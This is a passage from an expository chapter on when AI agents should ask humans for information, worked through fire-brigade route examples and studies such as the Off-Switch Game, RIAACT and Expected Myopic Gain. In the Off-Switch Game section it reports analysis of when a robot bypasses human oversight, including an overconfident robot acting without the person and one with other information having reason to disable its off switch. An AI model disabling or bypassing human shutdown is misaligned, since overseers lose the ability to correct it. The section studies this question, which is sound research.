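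A reply that was right when the user gave it can become wrong if she changes her mind. Friday's user may honestly ask for a 15-minute delay and then decide to finish a phone call. If there is a 2% chance in each minute that she changes her plans, the reply has an 18% chance of being out of date after 10 minutes and a 45% chance after half an hour. An agent can reduce this error by asking later, provided it still has time to act on the answer. In an MDP, the designer should put such changes in the transition probabilities, since they happen after the reply.

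Lies depend on what the person wants the agent to do. A resident of a street on Route 2 might want a fire engine near her house, so she reports that the bridge is down regardless of its condition. An agent that believes her always takes Route 2, and the brigade loses 3 minutes on average. If the agent learned to do the opposite of what her report suggested, she could start saying "good" instead. Her replies depend on how she expects the agent to use them, so a fixed error rate can't describe them.

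### A reply that can stop the agent

In the examples so far, the person supplies information or picks a route. She can also approve or veto the agent's proposal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this case to study when a robot has a reason to let a person switch it off.

The robot is considering an action whose utility to the person is U. She knows U, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three options:

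- act at once, bypassing the person, which yields U;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person either lets it go ahead or switches the robot off.

The robot's goal is to maximise the person's utility. On its own, the best it can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0. If it waits and she is rational, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so the outcome is never worse than 0. The gain from deferring to her is

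Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the gain cannot be negative, for the same reason that a free reply cannot hurt on average. The gain is strictly positive if the robot assigns some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

Suppose U is +6 or −4 with equal probability. Acting at once yields 1 on average, and switching off yields 0. Deferring yields 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3, so the robot gains 2 by waiting. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability ε, she sometimes stops the good action and sometimes allows the bad one:

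0.5 × (1 − ε) × 6 + 0.5 × ε × (−4) = 3 − 5ε

Deferring beats acting when ε is below 0.4. Unlike the brigade's agent, the robot has handed over the decision, so it cannot ignore a poor reply. At ε = 0.5, deferring yields 0.5, half of what acting yields.

The more confident the robot is, the less human error it should tolerate. If it assigns probability p to the good outcome, and p is high enough that it would otherwise act, deferring is better only when ε is below 2(1 − p) ÷ (2 + p). This limit is 40% at p = 0.5, 7% at p = 0.9 and 0.7% at p = 0.99. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where the robot is certain of U, waiting is optimal only if the person is perfectly rational.

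Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows it should drive there safely, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether it is doing so. They say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch.

### How much human error the robot can tolerate

To get a general result, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the person allows an action of utility U, and π′ the slope of that function. They show that

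Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

where C is the event that the person overrides the robot's own best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if these overrides were random, like a lightning strike that cut its power. The first term is what it gains because her choices depend on U, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty.

They model the person with the near-rational formula, here written π(U) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/β)). A larger β means a more erratic person, because β divides the utility. A normal belief with the same mean and spread as the gamble between +6 and −4 has μ = 1 and σ = 5. For this belief, the formula gives the following values.

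| Person | Gain because her choices depend on U | Loss from overrides if they were random | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses correctly | 1.96 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| Near-rational, β = 5 | 1.03 | 0.46 | 0.6 |
| Chooses at random | 0 | 0.50 | −0.5 |

When Δ is negative, the robot should act at once if μ is positive and switch itself off if μ is negative. If μ is exactly 0, the robot loses nothing by waiting, even if the near-rational person errs often.

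A designer can give a robot a stronger reason to wait by making it more uncertain about the person's preferences, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot first gets a noisy estimate of those preferences. Average utility was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. The loss from extra uncertainty was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, since it also had to pick which one to propose.

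Too little uncertainty is also harmful. Suppose the true odds of +6 and −4 are even, but the robot gives the good outcome a probability of 0.9. The person errs 10% of the time, and the robot will defer only if her error rate is below 7%, so it acts without her. It gets 1 on average, while deferring would have yielded 2.5. The robot has the right error rate for her but wrongly excludes her because it is overconfident about its own action.

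The game has only one decision, and the robot can learn about U only from the person's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source of information might have reason to disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

### An objection to the bell curve

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, object that normal beliefs and near-rational errors are often unnatural assumptions. People can choose badly because their preferences are inconsistent or because they cannot process data fast enough, as in millisecond stock trading. There is no reason for such errors to become rarer as the stakes rise, although the near-rational formula implies that they do.

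They instead model a person who makes the better choice with some probability and the worse one otherwise. They treat her as a rational player whose goals are sometimes the exact reverse of her real ones, so she either shares the robot's goals or wins whatever the robot loses. Treating her as rational lets them analyse the game with ordinary game theory, which assumes rational players.

The robot then needs only five numbers, whatever the shape of its belief: the probability that U is zero or more, the average of U when it is and when it isn't, and the probability that the person chooses correctly in each case. Let g be the probability that U is zero or more, with average U₊ in that case and U₋ otherwise. If ε₊ and ε₋ are her error rates in the two cases, then

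EU(defer) = g(1 − ε₊)U₊ + (1 − g)ε₋U₋

With equal odds of +6 and −4 and the same error rate for both, this is 3 − 5ε again. (The printed theorem puts the probability of a correct choice in the last term. Taken literally, a perfectly rational person would then allow every harmful action. The proof has the right probability.)

Separate error rates matter in practice. A person who approves everything and a person who vetoes everything are both wrong half the time, but deferring to them yields different values. The first has ε₊ = 0 and ε₋ = 1, so deferring to her yields 3 − 2 = 1, the same as the robot would get without her. Deferring to the second yields 0.

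The objection shows that the robot can compare its options without the bell curve. The main conclusion still holds, because deferring is still worthwhile only if the robot's doubts about the action are large enough compared with the person's errors. The objection also covers only a choice between two options. With ten routes, "the worse choice" could be any of nine, and the robot would have to know which ones the person tends to pick. Someone also still has to supply the error rates, which neither paper measures.

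### Fire engines with a human commander

Researchers including Scerri and Tambe later applied the ideas behind Electric Elves to disaster response, where the assumption that human input helps proved problematic. *The Future of Disaster Response*, by Schurr, Marecki and colleagues, describes DEFACTO, a system in which a person acts as incident commander for a team of simulated fire engines. Software agents assign the engines to burning buildings and can pass these decisions to the commander. An earlier study had concluded that human involvement always benefited such teams.

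Three volunteers each took part in 27 runs of 15 minutes, with 4, 6 or 10 fire engines and three arrangements for assigning tasks. In the first, the commander made all the assignments. In the second, each agent passed on any task it could not take up immediately. In the third, the whole team of agents tried to assign a task before passing it on. The researchers compared the number of buildings saved with the number saved when the agents worked alone from the same starting fires.

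With 4 engines, the arrangements that involved a person did better than the agents alone. With 10 engines, the agents alone did better than every such arrangement for two of the three volunteers. For two volunteers, the mixed arrangements did worse with 6 engines than with 4, although the agents alone improved with each addition.

A model by Schurr and colleagues predicted part of this. In it, the commander makes better decisions than the agents but starts later and can direct only a limited number of engines, so the agents overtake her as the team grows. It did not predict the drop at 6 engines, which they left unexplained. Since each result is an average of only three runs by one volunteer, some of the variation may be due to chance.

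The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of wrong replies. A slow commander can lose buildings without making a bad assignment, because fires spread while she decides. In the terms of the bridge example, the results combine ε with the loss from waiting. They still show that a person's input can make the outcome worse, and that a designer who tests a system with a few engines may draw the wrong conclusion about a larger team.

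A separate test suggests how much a commander's decision can depend on what she can see. Twenty people who knew a university campus assigned fire engines to two burning buildings using a flat map. When they saw the same scene in three dimensions, 90% changed their assignments. The researchers don't say whether the new assignments were better, and seeing a second view may itself have prompted people to reconsider. But an error rate measured with one display may not hold for another.

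### Checking a doubtful reply

In 2008, Schurr, Marecki and Tambe criticised earlier planning methods for assuming "the infallibility of human decisions". Their RIAACT system lets agents question a human decision that they expect to harm the team. It adds states in which the person and the agents disagree, and an action for trying to resolve the disagreement. Resolving a disagreement takes an uncertain amount of time, so the best action depends on how long remains before the deadline.

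In one set of calculations, resolving a disagreement took 9 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If the person had control and more than 3.6 seconds remained, the best plan was for her to decide. With less time, the best plan was for her to hand the decision back to the agents, who were faster but made poorer choices on average. If the agents had decided and she disagreed, it was best to try to resolve the disagreement only with at least 14.8 seconds left.

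The researchers then tested the plans in DEFACTO with six fire engines and a simulated commander, averaging 50 runs for each condition. RIAACT saved more buildings than a team that always accepted the commander's decision or one that always rejected it. Its advantage shrank as disagreements took longer to resolve, but even the smallest difference was statistically significant (p = 0.016). The researchers had set the chance that an objection was useful at one half, which favours checking because checking is most valuable when the team has little idea who is right.

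The brigade can calculate how much time it would save by checking the reply with someone who could settle the matter for certain. If the person is wrong 20% of the time and says "bad", the agent's belief falls to 0.27, and a check would save another 4.1 minutes on average. If the person says "good", a check would save 2.1 minutes. If checking takes three minutes, the agent should do it only when the reply is "bad".

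### Learning how reliable a person is

An agent rarely knows ε, but it can learn about it from the person's replies. Suppose it thinks she is equally likely to be a good source, who is wrong 10% of the time, or a useless one, who is wrong half the time. Her average error rate is 0.3, so following her is worth 1.5 minutes. If she says "good" and the brigade finds the bridge standing, the probability that she is a good source rises from 0.5 to 0.64, and following her next time, if the odds are the same, is worth 2.4 minutes. But if she says "bad", the brigade takes Route 2 and never sees the bridge, so the agent cannot check her answer this way.

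The agent can still learn something about how reliable the person is by comparing her answer with what it already believes. If it is 60% sure that the bridge is standing, the reply "bad" is only mildly surprising, and lowers the probability that she is a good source to 0.46. If it had been 95% sure, the same reply would lower that probability to 0.22.

Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) built this reasoning into a POMDP by treating the adviser's reliability as part of the hidden state. They represent reliability with a rationality coefficient λ, which takes one of five values from 0 (random suggestions) to 10 (almost perfect ones). The agent holds a belief over every combination of reliability and state of the world, and updates its belief about both after each suggestion. It can also allow for tiredness or changing conditions by assuming a small chance, such as 5%, that the reliability changes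 at each step.

The agent first received a suggestion at every step. In the game where it chases a hidden target, an agent without suggestions scored −10.7. When the true λ was 1, a naive agent that made no allowance for reliability did worse, scoring −13.7. The learning agent scored −8.0, the same as one given the correct λ from the start.

In the next experiment, the agent had to ask for each suggestion and lost a turn each time, while the target kept moving. The table shows average scores per trial over 10,000 simulations of 15 trials each. The agent scored −10.77 without asking.

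| True λ of the adviser | Agent that assumes λ = 5 | Agent that learns λ | Agent that learns λ and expects it to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | −15.01 | −11.28 | −12.64 |
| 1 | −11.74 | −11.01 | −11.09 |
| 2 | −9.41 | −9.13 | −9.15 |
| 5 | −7.34 | −7.36 | −7.41 |
| 10 | −7.05 | −7.06 | −7.17 |

With a random adviser, the agent that assumed λ = 5 asked almost 22 questions per trial and took 85 steps to catch the target, while an agent that never asked took 35. The learning agent soon stopped asking and averaged one question every three trials. With a good adviser, it did almost as well as if it had known from the start that the adviser was good.

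When the adviser was poor (λ = 0 and λ = 1), the learning agents scored slightly worse than an agent that never asked. This was because they used turns on suggestions that were not worth the delay, which they could find out only by asking.

Expecting the adviser's reliability to change also has a drawback. In simulations where the adviser's quality rose and fell, the agent that expected changes recovered much faster after a drop. But with an adviser who was always random, it kept asking almost six questions per trial, because its belief about the adviser's reliability drifted back towards an even spread over the five values within about 33 steps, roughly the length of one trial.

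In the rock-collecting game, the learning agents never asked for a suggestion, even when the adviser was nearly perfect, and so missed the same 1.6 points as the robot that assumed λ = 1. Under their initial belief, the first question did not seem worth the penalty for asking, so they never got the evidence that would have changed that belief. A designer can avoid this by giving the agents a more favourable initial belief or removing the penalty for the first few questions.

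All these advisers were computer programs, and most of them followed the same formula that the agent used to interpret them. The method also has no value of λ to represent someone whose advice is worse than random. The misinformed commander always recommends the bridge when it has collapsed, but the agent could at best conclude that her suggestions are noise. It would not learn to do the opposite, which would save the brigade 3 minutes per journey.

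## Asking as one step in a longer plan

Most of the calculations so far have been for a single question asked before a single choice of route. But a brigade on the road can ask now or further along the route, ask a second question after the first reply, or drive on until it sees the bridge. Each option affects the value of the others, so the agent has to evaluate them together.

### The recursive equation

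A POMDP makes this possible because asking is one of the agent's actions and the agent acts on a belief. Let V(b) be the highest expected total reward that the agent can still obtain when its belief is b. Let Q(b, a) be the expected total if it takes action a now and makes the best possible choices afterwards. For a question q,

Q(b, ask q) = −c(q) + Σ_r P(r | b, q) V(b_r)

- c(q) is the cost of the question, including the wait and the interruption.
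- P(r | b, q) is the reply model's probability for reply r to question q, with silence counted as a reply.
- b_r is the updated belief after reply r.
- V(b_r) is the best total the agent can expect from that point on.

Driving has an equation of the same form. The agent receives an immediate reward, which is minus the minutes spent, and may observe something on the way, such as rubble in the road. It then continues from its new belief:

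Q(b, drive) = R(b, drive) + Σ_o P(o | b, drive) V(b_o)

V(b) is the largest of these values over everything the agent could do next, including every question it could ask:

V(b) = max_a Q(b, a)

V therefore appears on both sides of the equation, which makes it recursive. In the equation for asking, V(b_r) already includes the value of all driving after the reply and of any further questions, so adding a separate bonus for follow-up questions would count them twice.

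If the agent simply picks a route after the reply, V(b_r) is the expected utility of the better route, and the equation becomes the one-decision formula minus the time spent on the call. For an accurate person and a 2-minute call, Q(0.6, ask) = −2 + 0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × (−25) = −18, compared with −22 for driving off at once. In the meeting MDP of Scerri and colleagues, a reply always ends the decision.

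Unanswered calls show how later questions enter V. When the person answers half of all calls, each attempt takes 2 minutes and silence is not evidence about the bridge, a single call has a net value of 1 minute. But after an unanswered call the agent still has a belief of 0.6 and can try again, so

V(0.6) = −2 + 0.5 × (−16) + 0.5 × V(0.6)

If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, the solution is −20, and the option of calling is worth 2 minutes instead of 1.

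If a question takes up a time step, an agent that discounts the future also multiplies the sum by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

Q(b, ask q) = −c(q) + γ Σ_r P(r | b, q) V(b_r)

With γ = 0.95, a question that takes one step reduces the value of a later reward from 100 to 95, even if asking has no other penalty. The meaning of γ depends on the length of a step, as Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of software agents that offer help without waiting for an instruction. A factor of 0.99 per minute is equivalent to about 0.55 per hour.

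The brigade's agent doesn't need a discount factor, because it already loses a point for every minute that passes. Adding one carelessly could even make it stall. If it records the whole journey as −22 at the moment of departure and γ is 0.9, asking a useless question first, with no penalty for asking, improves the total from −22 to −19.8. Subtracting a point for each minute as it passes, including minutes on the phone, prevents this.

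Tang and colleagues model four kinds of action in one POMDP: staying silent, asking, offering help that the user can reject, and acting. Staying silent lets the agent observe more and intervene later, so its value also comes from V. They use the model to compare systems and don't assume that existing systems solve it.

The survey's model also separates what the agent believes from what it has permission to do. Suppose a private road would get the brigade to the fire in 12 minutes instead of 22, but only the owner can open it to them. If the probability that he would agree is 0.5, asking him saves 0.5 × (22 − 12) = 5 minutes on average, before subtracting the time the call takes. In the model, only his verified permission can add the road to the agent's list of actions, so the brigade may not use it merely because the agent is 99% sure that he would agree.

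### How timing changes the value

An accurate reply about the bridge saves the brigade an average of 6 minutes if it asks at the fire station. Suppose the brigade instead sets off on Route 1 and asks after 5 minutes. The rest of Route 1 takes 5 minutes if the bridge stands and 35 if it has collapsed. Switching to Route 2 takes 30 minutes, 5 to turn back and 25 to drive the route.

Without a reply, the brigade drives on, and the rest of the journey takes 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 35 = 17 minutes on average. With an accurate reply, it takes 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 30 = 15 minutes, so the same question is now worth only 2 minutes. A reply of "bad" still changes the route, but switching saves 5 minutes instead of 15 because the brigade has to drive the first stretch twice.

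If the reply arrives t minutes into Route 1, its value is 0.4 × (15 − 2t) = 6 − 0.8t minutes.

| Reply arrives | Minutes saved by turning back if the bridge is down | Value of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| At the station | 15 | 6 |
| After 2 minutes | 11 | 4.4 |
| After 5 minutes | 5 | 2 |
| After 7.5 minutes | 0 | 0 |

The agent should still not always wait at the station for an answer. If a call takes 2 minutes, waiting always delays the brigade by that long, so it saves 6 − 2 = 4 minutes on average. Calling while driving along Route 1 saves 6 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4 minutes, because the brigade loses 4 minutes driving out and back only if the bridge has collapsed, which happens 40% of the time.

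Asking is also less valuable when the brigade will get the information anyway. Suppose the crew can see the bridge from a bend in the road 2 minutes along Route 1. They can drive to the bend, look, and turn back if necessary, which takes 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 29 = 17.6 minutes on average. A call from the station could cut this to 16 minutes, so its value is 1.6 minutes and a two-minute call is not worth making. An agent that ignored the bend would value the same call at 6 minutes and make it.

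### Questions whose values do not add up

Now suppose that Route 1 crosses two bridges, each standing with probability 0.5, independently of the other. Route 1 takes 10 minutes if both stand and 40 otherwise, while Route 2 always takes 20. The chance that both stand is 0.25, so Route 1 averages 32.5 minutes and the brigade takes Route 2.

The agent can ask about either bridge and get an accurate reply. If that bridge has collapsed, the brigade takes Route 2. If it is standing, the chance that both bridges are standing rises to 0.5, but Route 1 still averages 25 minutes, so the brigade still takes Route 2. The question has no value by itself because neither reply changes the route.

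If the agent asks about both bridges, there is a 25% chance it learns that Route 1 is clear. The average journey is then 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 20 = 17.5 minutes, so the two questions together are worth 2.5 minutes. Howard described this effect in 1966.

An agent with one-step lookahead values each question as if it were the last one it could ask. It assigns both questions a value of zero, so it never asks either, however little effort asking takes.

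The recursive equation avoids the mistake because V includes the other question. After one good reply, a second accurate reply would reduce the average journey from 20 minutes to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15. If each question costs c minutes, the best total after a good first reply is therefore −15 − c, provided c is less than 5. After a bad first reply it is −20. Asking the first question then has the value

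−c + 0.5 × (−15 − c) + 0.5 × (−20) = −17.5 − 1.5c

This is better than the −20 of driving off at once when c is less than 1.67 minutes.

| Plan | Average journey | Average cost of questions | Worthwhile if a question costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Route 2 without asking | 20 minutes | 0 | – |
| Ask about one bridge only | 20 minutes | c | never |
| Ask about both bridges regardless | 17.5 minutes | 2c | 1.25 minutes |
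| Ask about the second only if the first stands | 17.5 minutes | 1.5c | 1.67 minutes |

Asking about the bridges one at a time leads to the same route choices as always asking about both. It takes fewer questions when the first bridge has collapsed, because that answer alone determines the route.

The order of the questions can matter too. Suppose one bridge is standing with probability 0.4 and the other with probability 0.625, so the chance that both are standing is still 0.25. If the agent asks about the weaker bridge first, it needs the second question only 40% of the time, and asking is worthwhile when each question takes less than 1.79 minutes. If it starts with the stronger bridge, the limit is 1.54 minutes. At 1.6 minutes a question, the agent should ask about the weaker bridge first, but not asking at all would be better than starting with the stronger one.

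An agent that looks two questions ahead can see the benefit of asking when there are two bridges. If Route 1 has three bridges in a row, each standing with probability 0.63, it is still slower on average than Route 2 after two good replies, so the agent has to look three questions ahead to see any benefit in asking the first.

The values of two calls can also overlap. Calling two accurate people about the original single bridge saves an expected 6 minutes, the same as calling one, but an agent that added the values of the two calls would expect to save 12.

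### Why exact planning is hard

Solving the recursive equation takes a lot of computation. If an agent has ten possible questions, each with two possible replies, the first exchange can go 20 ways. Looking five questions ahead means considering 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences, not counting any driving actions. Standard solution methods also cannot handle the POMDP that Boutilier wrote for questioning a user, because its preferences and questions span a continuous range.

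The problem can remain hard even when the person's goal is the only thing the agent doesn't know. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* examines this case. A person and a software assistant take turns acting. The assistant can see the state of the world and everything the person does, but not her goal, which stays fixed throughout the task. The paper proves that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether the assistant has a policy that reaches a given expected reward within a limited number of steps.

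PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long the computation takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in the class. No known method solves such problems quickly in all cases, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

The proof translates a known PSPACE-complete problem into an assistance task. The problem is to decide whether a logical formula of this form is true: for every x₁ there is an x₂ such that, for every x₃, and so on, all the conditions in a list hold. In the task, the person sets x₁, x₃ and the other "for every" variables at random, and the assistant sets the rest. The person's hidden goal is one of the conditions, and the assistant receives a reward of 1 if that condition holds at the end.

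If the formula is true, the assistant can satisfy every condition whatever the person does, so it can guarantee a reward of 1. If the formula is false, every policy will sometimes fail to satisfy the hidden condition, so the expected reward is below 1. A method that could determine whether an expected reward of 1 is possible would therefore determine whether the formula is true.

The result holds even if every action has a fixed effect on the world. For POMDPs in general, fixed effects make the same problem NP-complete, which computer scientists believe is an easier class. They don't help here because the person's choices can still be random. Letting the assistant ask questions doesn't remove the difficulty either, since a general planning method would still have to handle people who never answer.

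This is a worst-case result. The paper calls the tasks in its proof "quite pathological" because the person's actions reveal practically nothing about her goal until it is too late to use the information. Walking towards the kitchen, for example, normally reveals more about a person's goal.

The paper therefore also studies a more restricted assistant, which offers a helpful action before each of the person's moves. If the offer suits what she wants to do, she accepts it and the assistant earns one point. If it doesn't, she ignores it. A short-sighted assistant does well here. On average, the number of points it loses compared with an assistant that knows the goal is at most the entropy of its initial belief about the goal. With eight equally likely goals, that is at most three points, however long the task lasts. However, a wrong offer does no harm in this model, whereas a brigade that takes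 the wrong road loses 15 minutes.

The difficulty also depends on what the agent has to plan over. Mouaddib models how and when a human operator intervenes in a system they control jointly with a machine, and proves that this model reduces to a standard MDP. The time needed to solve an MDP grows only polynomially with the number of states, but a detailed model can have very many states.

### Expected Myopic Gain

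A practical compromise is to plan the agent's actions far ahead but value each question as if it were the last. Cohn, Maxim and colleagues (2010) developed this approach in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*. Their EMG algorithm is for an agent, such as a robotic vehicle, that acts for a human operator in an MDP it only partly knows. The agent may be unsure of the rewards or of the transition probabilities, such as the chance that a road is passable.

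The algorithm needs these inputs:

- the agent's current state;
- a probability distribution over the MDPs that might be the true one, which serves as its belief;
- a list of questions it can ask, with the cost of each;
- a way to predict the replies and update the belief after each one;
- a planning method that finds the best policy for a given belief.

It then works as follows:

1. Find the best policy under the present belief. Call this the old policy.
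2. Take one question and one possible reply to it. Update the belief as if the operator had given that reply.
3. Find the best policy under the updated belief. Call this the new policy.
4. Calculate the expected total reward of both policies under the updated belief, and subtract the old policy's total from the new policy's. The difference is the gain from that reply.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other replies, and average the gains using the probabilities of the replies.
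6. Repeat this for every question, subtract the costs, and ask the question with the highest result if it is above zero. Otherwise, act on the old policy.

For the original bridge, the old policy is to take Route 1, and step 4 gives the following gains.

| Reply | Probability | New policy's total | Old policy's total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.6 | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Bad | 0.4 | −25 | −40 | 15 |

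The average gain is 0.4 × 15 = 6 minutes, as before. Cohn and colleagues explain why the algorithm evaluates the old policy again after the reply. If the agent instead compared the new total with the −22 it expected beforehand, "bad" would appear to lose 3 minutes and "good" to gain 12, although only "bad" improves the brigade's decision.

Those figures also average to 6, so the choice of method makes no difference if the reply model agrees with the belief. When the two conflict, neither method is reliable. For example, with the earlier belief of 0.6 and reply model of 0.9, the comparison with −22 gives 10.5 minutes and EMG gives 1.5.

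Step 3 takes most of the time because the agent must replan for every possible reply to every question. When the possible replies were continuous, Cohn and colleagues sampled them and found that 200 samples were enough for questions about transition probabilities and 500 for questions about rewards. In one of their test problems, the agent can ask about 32 location-action pairs. With 200 sampled replies for each pair, it plans about 6,400 times to choose one question.

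The agent can reduce the computation in each round of planning by solving one averaged MDP instead of considering all the possible ones. If only the rewards are uncertain, the best policy for the averaged MDP is also the best policy given the agent's uncertainty. If the transition probabilities are uncertain, averaging is exact only when the agent can never return to a state it has left.

Cohn and colleagues prove that EMG selects the best possible question if the agent can ask exactly one question, which it must ask in its current state, and if it must commit to a fixed policy after the reply. The brigade with two bridges does not meet the first condition, and EMG would value both of its questions at zero. The brigade that will see the bridge from the bend does not meet the second, and EMG would overvalue its call.

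### What happens when the conditions fail

Cohn and colleagues tested EMG on two small problems. In the tree problem, the agent makes two moves and ends in one of four states. In the grid problem, it crosses nine squares to reach a goal, and a wrong step can lead to a heavy penalty. They drew 10,000 random versions of each problem, repeated this ten times, and measured how much each question raised the agent's total reward.

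They compared EMG with asking a random question and with asking the best fixed question, the one with the highest average value across all the versions. A real agent could not know in advance which question that would be. In a further test, the agent could ask two questions, running EMG again after the first reply.

| Problem and type of question | One random question | One EMG question | Best fixed question | Two EMG questions | Best fixed pair |
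|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, transitions | 0.014 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.038 |
| Grid, transitions | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| Tree, rewards | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.059 | 0.096 | 0.097 |
| Grid, rewards | 0.85 | 1.23 | 1.34 | 2.31 | 2.13 |

Valuing questions one at a time did little harm here. With two questions, EMG beat the best fixed pair in two of the four cases, because it could choose the second question after seeing the first reply. But the researchers could not compare it with the best adaptive plan for two questions, which would have taken too much computation to find. These problems also lacked the all-or-nothing structure of the two bridges, where one reply alone has no value.

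They then broke the second condition by giving the agent one or two random pieces of information after its question, without warning. EMG still chose good questions but overestimated their value. For transitions in the tree, it predicted a gain of 0.021, but the question added only 0.016 when one extra piece followed and 0.012 when two did. With a penalty of 0.015 for asking, the agent in the second case would have asked and ended up worse off.

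In the last test, the agent could wait before asking its one question. Cohn and colleagues proposed a simple rule for when to wait. If the best plan starts with the same action whatever the reply, the agent takes that action first and then reconsiders. In the tree, the first move leads to one of two branches. An agent that asks about one branch before moving has only a 50% chance of reaching it, but an agent that moves first can ask about the branch it has reached.

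In the grid, this rule raised the value of a question about transitions from 0.72 to 0.87. Even waiting for a random length of time raised it to 0.75. The rule made no difference for questions about rewards, because knowing where the rewards are is useful from the first step.

The rule assumes the operator replies instantly. If both of the brigade's routes start on the same road, the agent would not call until the fork, and the crew would wait there 2 minutes for a reply. Calling on the way would avoid this delay.

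### Choosing by value or by uncertainty

EMG is slow, so it has to produce better questions than a faster method would. *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* (Cohn, Durfee and Singh, 2011) compares EMG with Active Sampling, which Lopes, Melo and Montesano published in 2009. With both methods, the agent asks the operator what she would do in a particular situation, which it may not have reached yet. The agent has an accurate model of how the world works but not of which rewards she cares about.

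Under Active Sampling, the agent asks about the situation where it is most uncertain which action the operator would choose, as measured by entropy. Like information gain, this measure does not account for how much the choice matters. It also does not account for how likely the agent is to reach that situation. Under EMG, the agent instead calculates how each possible answer would change its plan. It uses the near-rational formula to turn the operator's choice of action into evidence about her rewards.

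The researchers first used Puddle World, a grid of 441 squares with two centres that each spread either reward or penalty to nearby squares. The agent started in a corner, considered 2,500 possible arrangements of rewards, and asked up to five questions. The researchers measured policy loss, the difference in total reward between the operator's own policy and the agent's. They repeated the test with four discount factors. At 0.2, a reward two steps away counts for 4% of its value, while at 0.999 a reward a thousand steps away counts for 37%.

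| Discount factor | Result over five questions |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | EMG was better throughout, and Active Sampling was about as good as asking at random |
| 0.9 | EMG was better for the first four questions |
| 0.99 | EMG was better at first, and Active Sampling was better after four and five questions |
| 0.999 | EMG was better again |

EMG had the lowest loss after the first question in all four cases, as expected from the proof. Later rewards hardly counted when the discount factor was low, so EMG asked about squares near the start. With a very high discount factor, it asked where the best place to settle was, because a brief walk through a puddle had little effect on the total reward. Active Sampling did not show this pattern. At a discount factor of 0.2, however, even the agent that chose questions at random had an average loss below 0.001, so better questions made little practical difference.

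The reversal at 0.99 is an example of the weakness of one-step lookahead. EMG chose the best question at each point, but Active Sampling's questions were more useful in combination.

The second test was a driving simulation in which the agent changes lanes in traffic and has to learn which of 1,000 sets of preferences the operator has. There are infinitely many traffic situations, so both methods chose from random samples of them. Active Sampling could evaluate a situation about 200 times faster than EMG. It found better questions when there were less than about 3 seconds to choose a single question, but EMG was better with more time because Active Sampling stopped improving as it considered more situations.

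Combining Active Sampling with EMG worked at least as well as either method alone at every time limit. Active Sampling ranked 16 random situations, and EMG evaluated them in that order until time ran out. The combination succeeded because a reply that the agent can already predict can't change its plan, so a quick test of uncertainty removes many useless questions before the slower calculation starts. This reason doesn't depend on the computers and programs of 2011, although the 3-second threshold does.

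In a short version of the study, Cohn and colleagues report that EMG choosing from 16 situations did better than Active Sampling choosing from 1,024. They also note that Active Sampling ranks questions without estimating how much reward they would add, so an agent could use it to choose among questions but not to decide whether any of them is worth the cost of asking.

The comparison favours both methods because a computer program played the operator, and in every trial the researchers drew its preferences from the same distribution that the agent held as its initial belief. The agent was therefore never wrong about which preferences were possible or how likely they were. Real operators might have preferences the agent had not considered. They would also have to understand questions about imaginary traffic situations, which Cohn and colleagues suggest presenting with a video clip or an annotated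 picture.

### Looking for a better question

EMG can only choose from the questions on its list, and a longer list takes longer to evaluate. In his doctoral thesis, *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, Cohn (2016) instead considers what the ideal question would be if the agent could ask anything, with a limit only on the number of possible replies. He proves that an agent that asks a single question does best by asking the person to choose from a set of ways the agent could behave.

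For the brigade with two bridges, this would be "Should we take Route 1 or Route 2?" If the person knows the condition of both bridges and wants the fastest journey, her answer is worth the full 2.5 minutes. The agent needs only one question, so asking is worthwhile at any cost below 2.5 minutes, compared with 1.67 minutes for asking about the bridges in turn. One-step lookahead also gives the correct value for this question, because no second question is needed.

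Often the agent can't ask its ideal question, perhaps because nobody knows about both bridges. Cohn's method then uses the ideal question as a guide. The agent works out which dilemma it would most like to resolve and looks for an available question that would help resolve it. Cohn found that this picks a question nearly as good as the best available one if the available questions cover a balanced range and include some valuable ones. The two questions about single bridges don't meet the second condition because each is worth nothing alone, so an agent limited to them still has to plan two questions ahead.

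## Estimating the value of a question with a language model

Cohn's ideal question has a short list of possible replies, but people who talk freely give replies that nobody listed. A person asked about the bridge might say, "It was fine an hour ago, but there's a lorry across it." The agent cannot work out a probability for every possible sentence, so it has to estimate the sum over replies from a few examples. Recent systems get these examples from a language model, a program that has learned to continue text and can therefore write plausible questions and replies.

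### Ranking questions on a help forum

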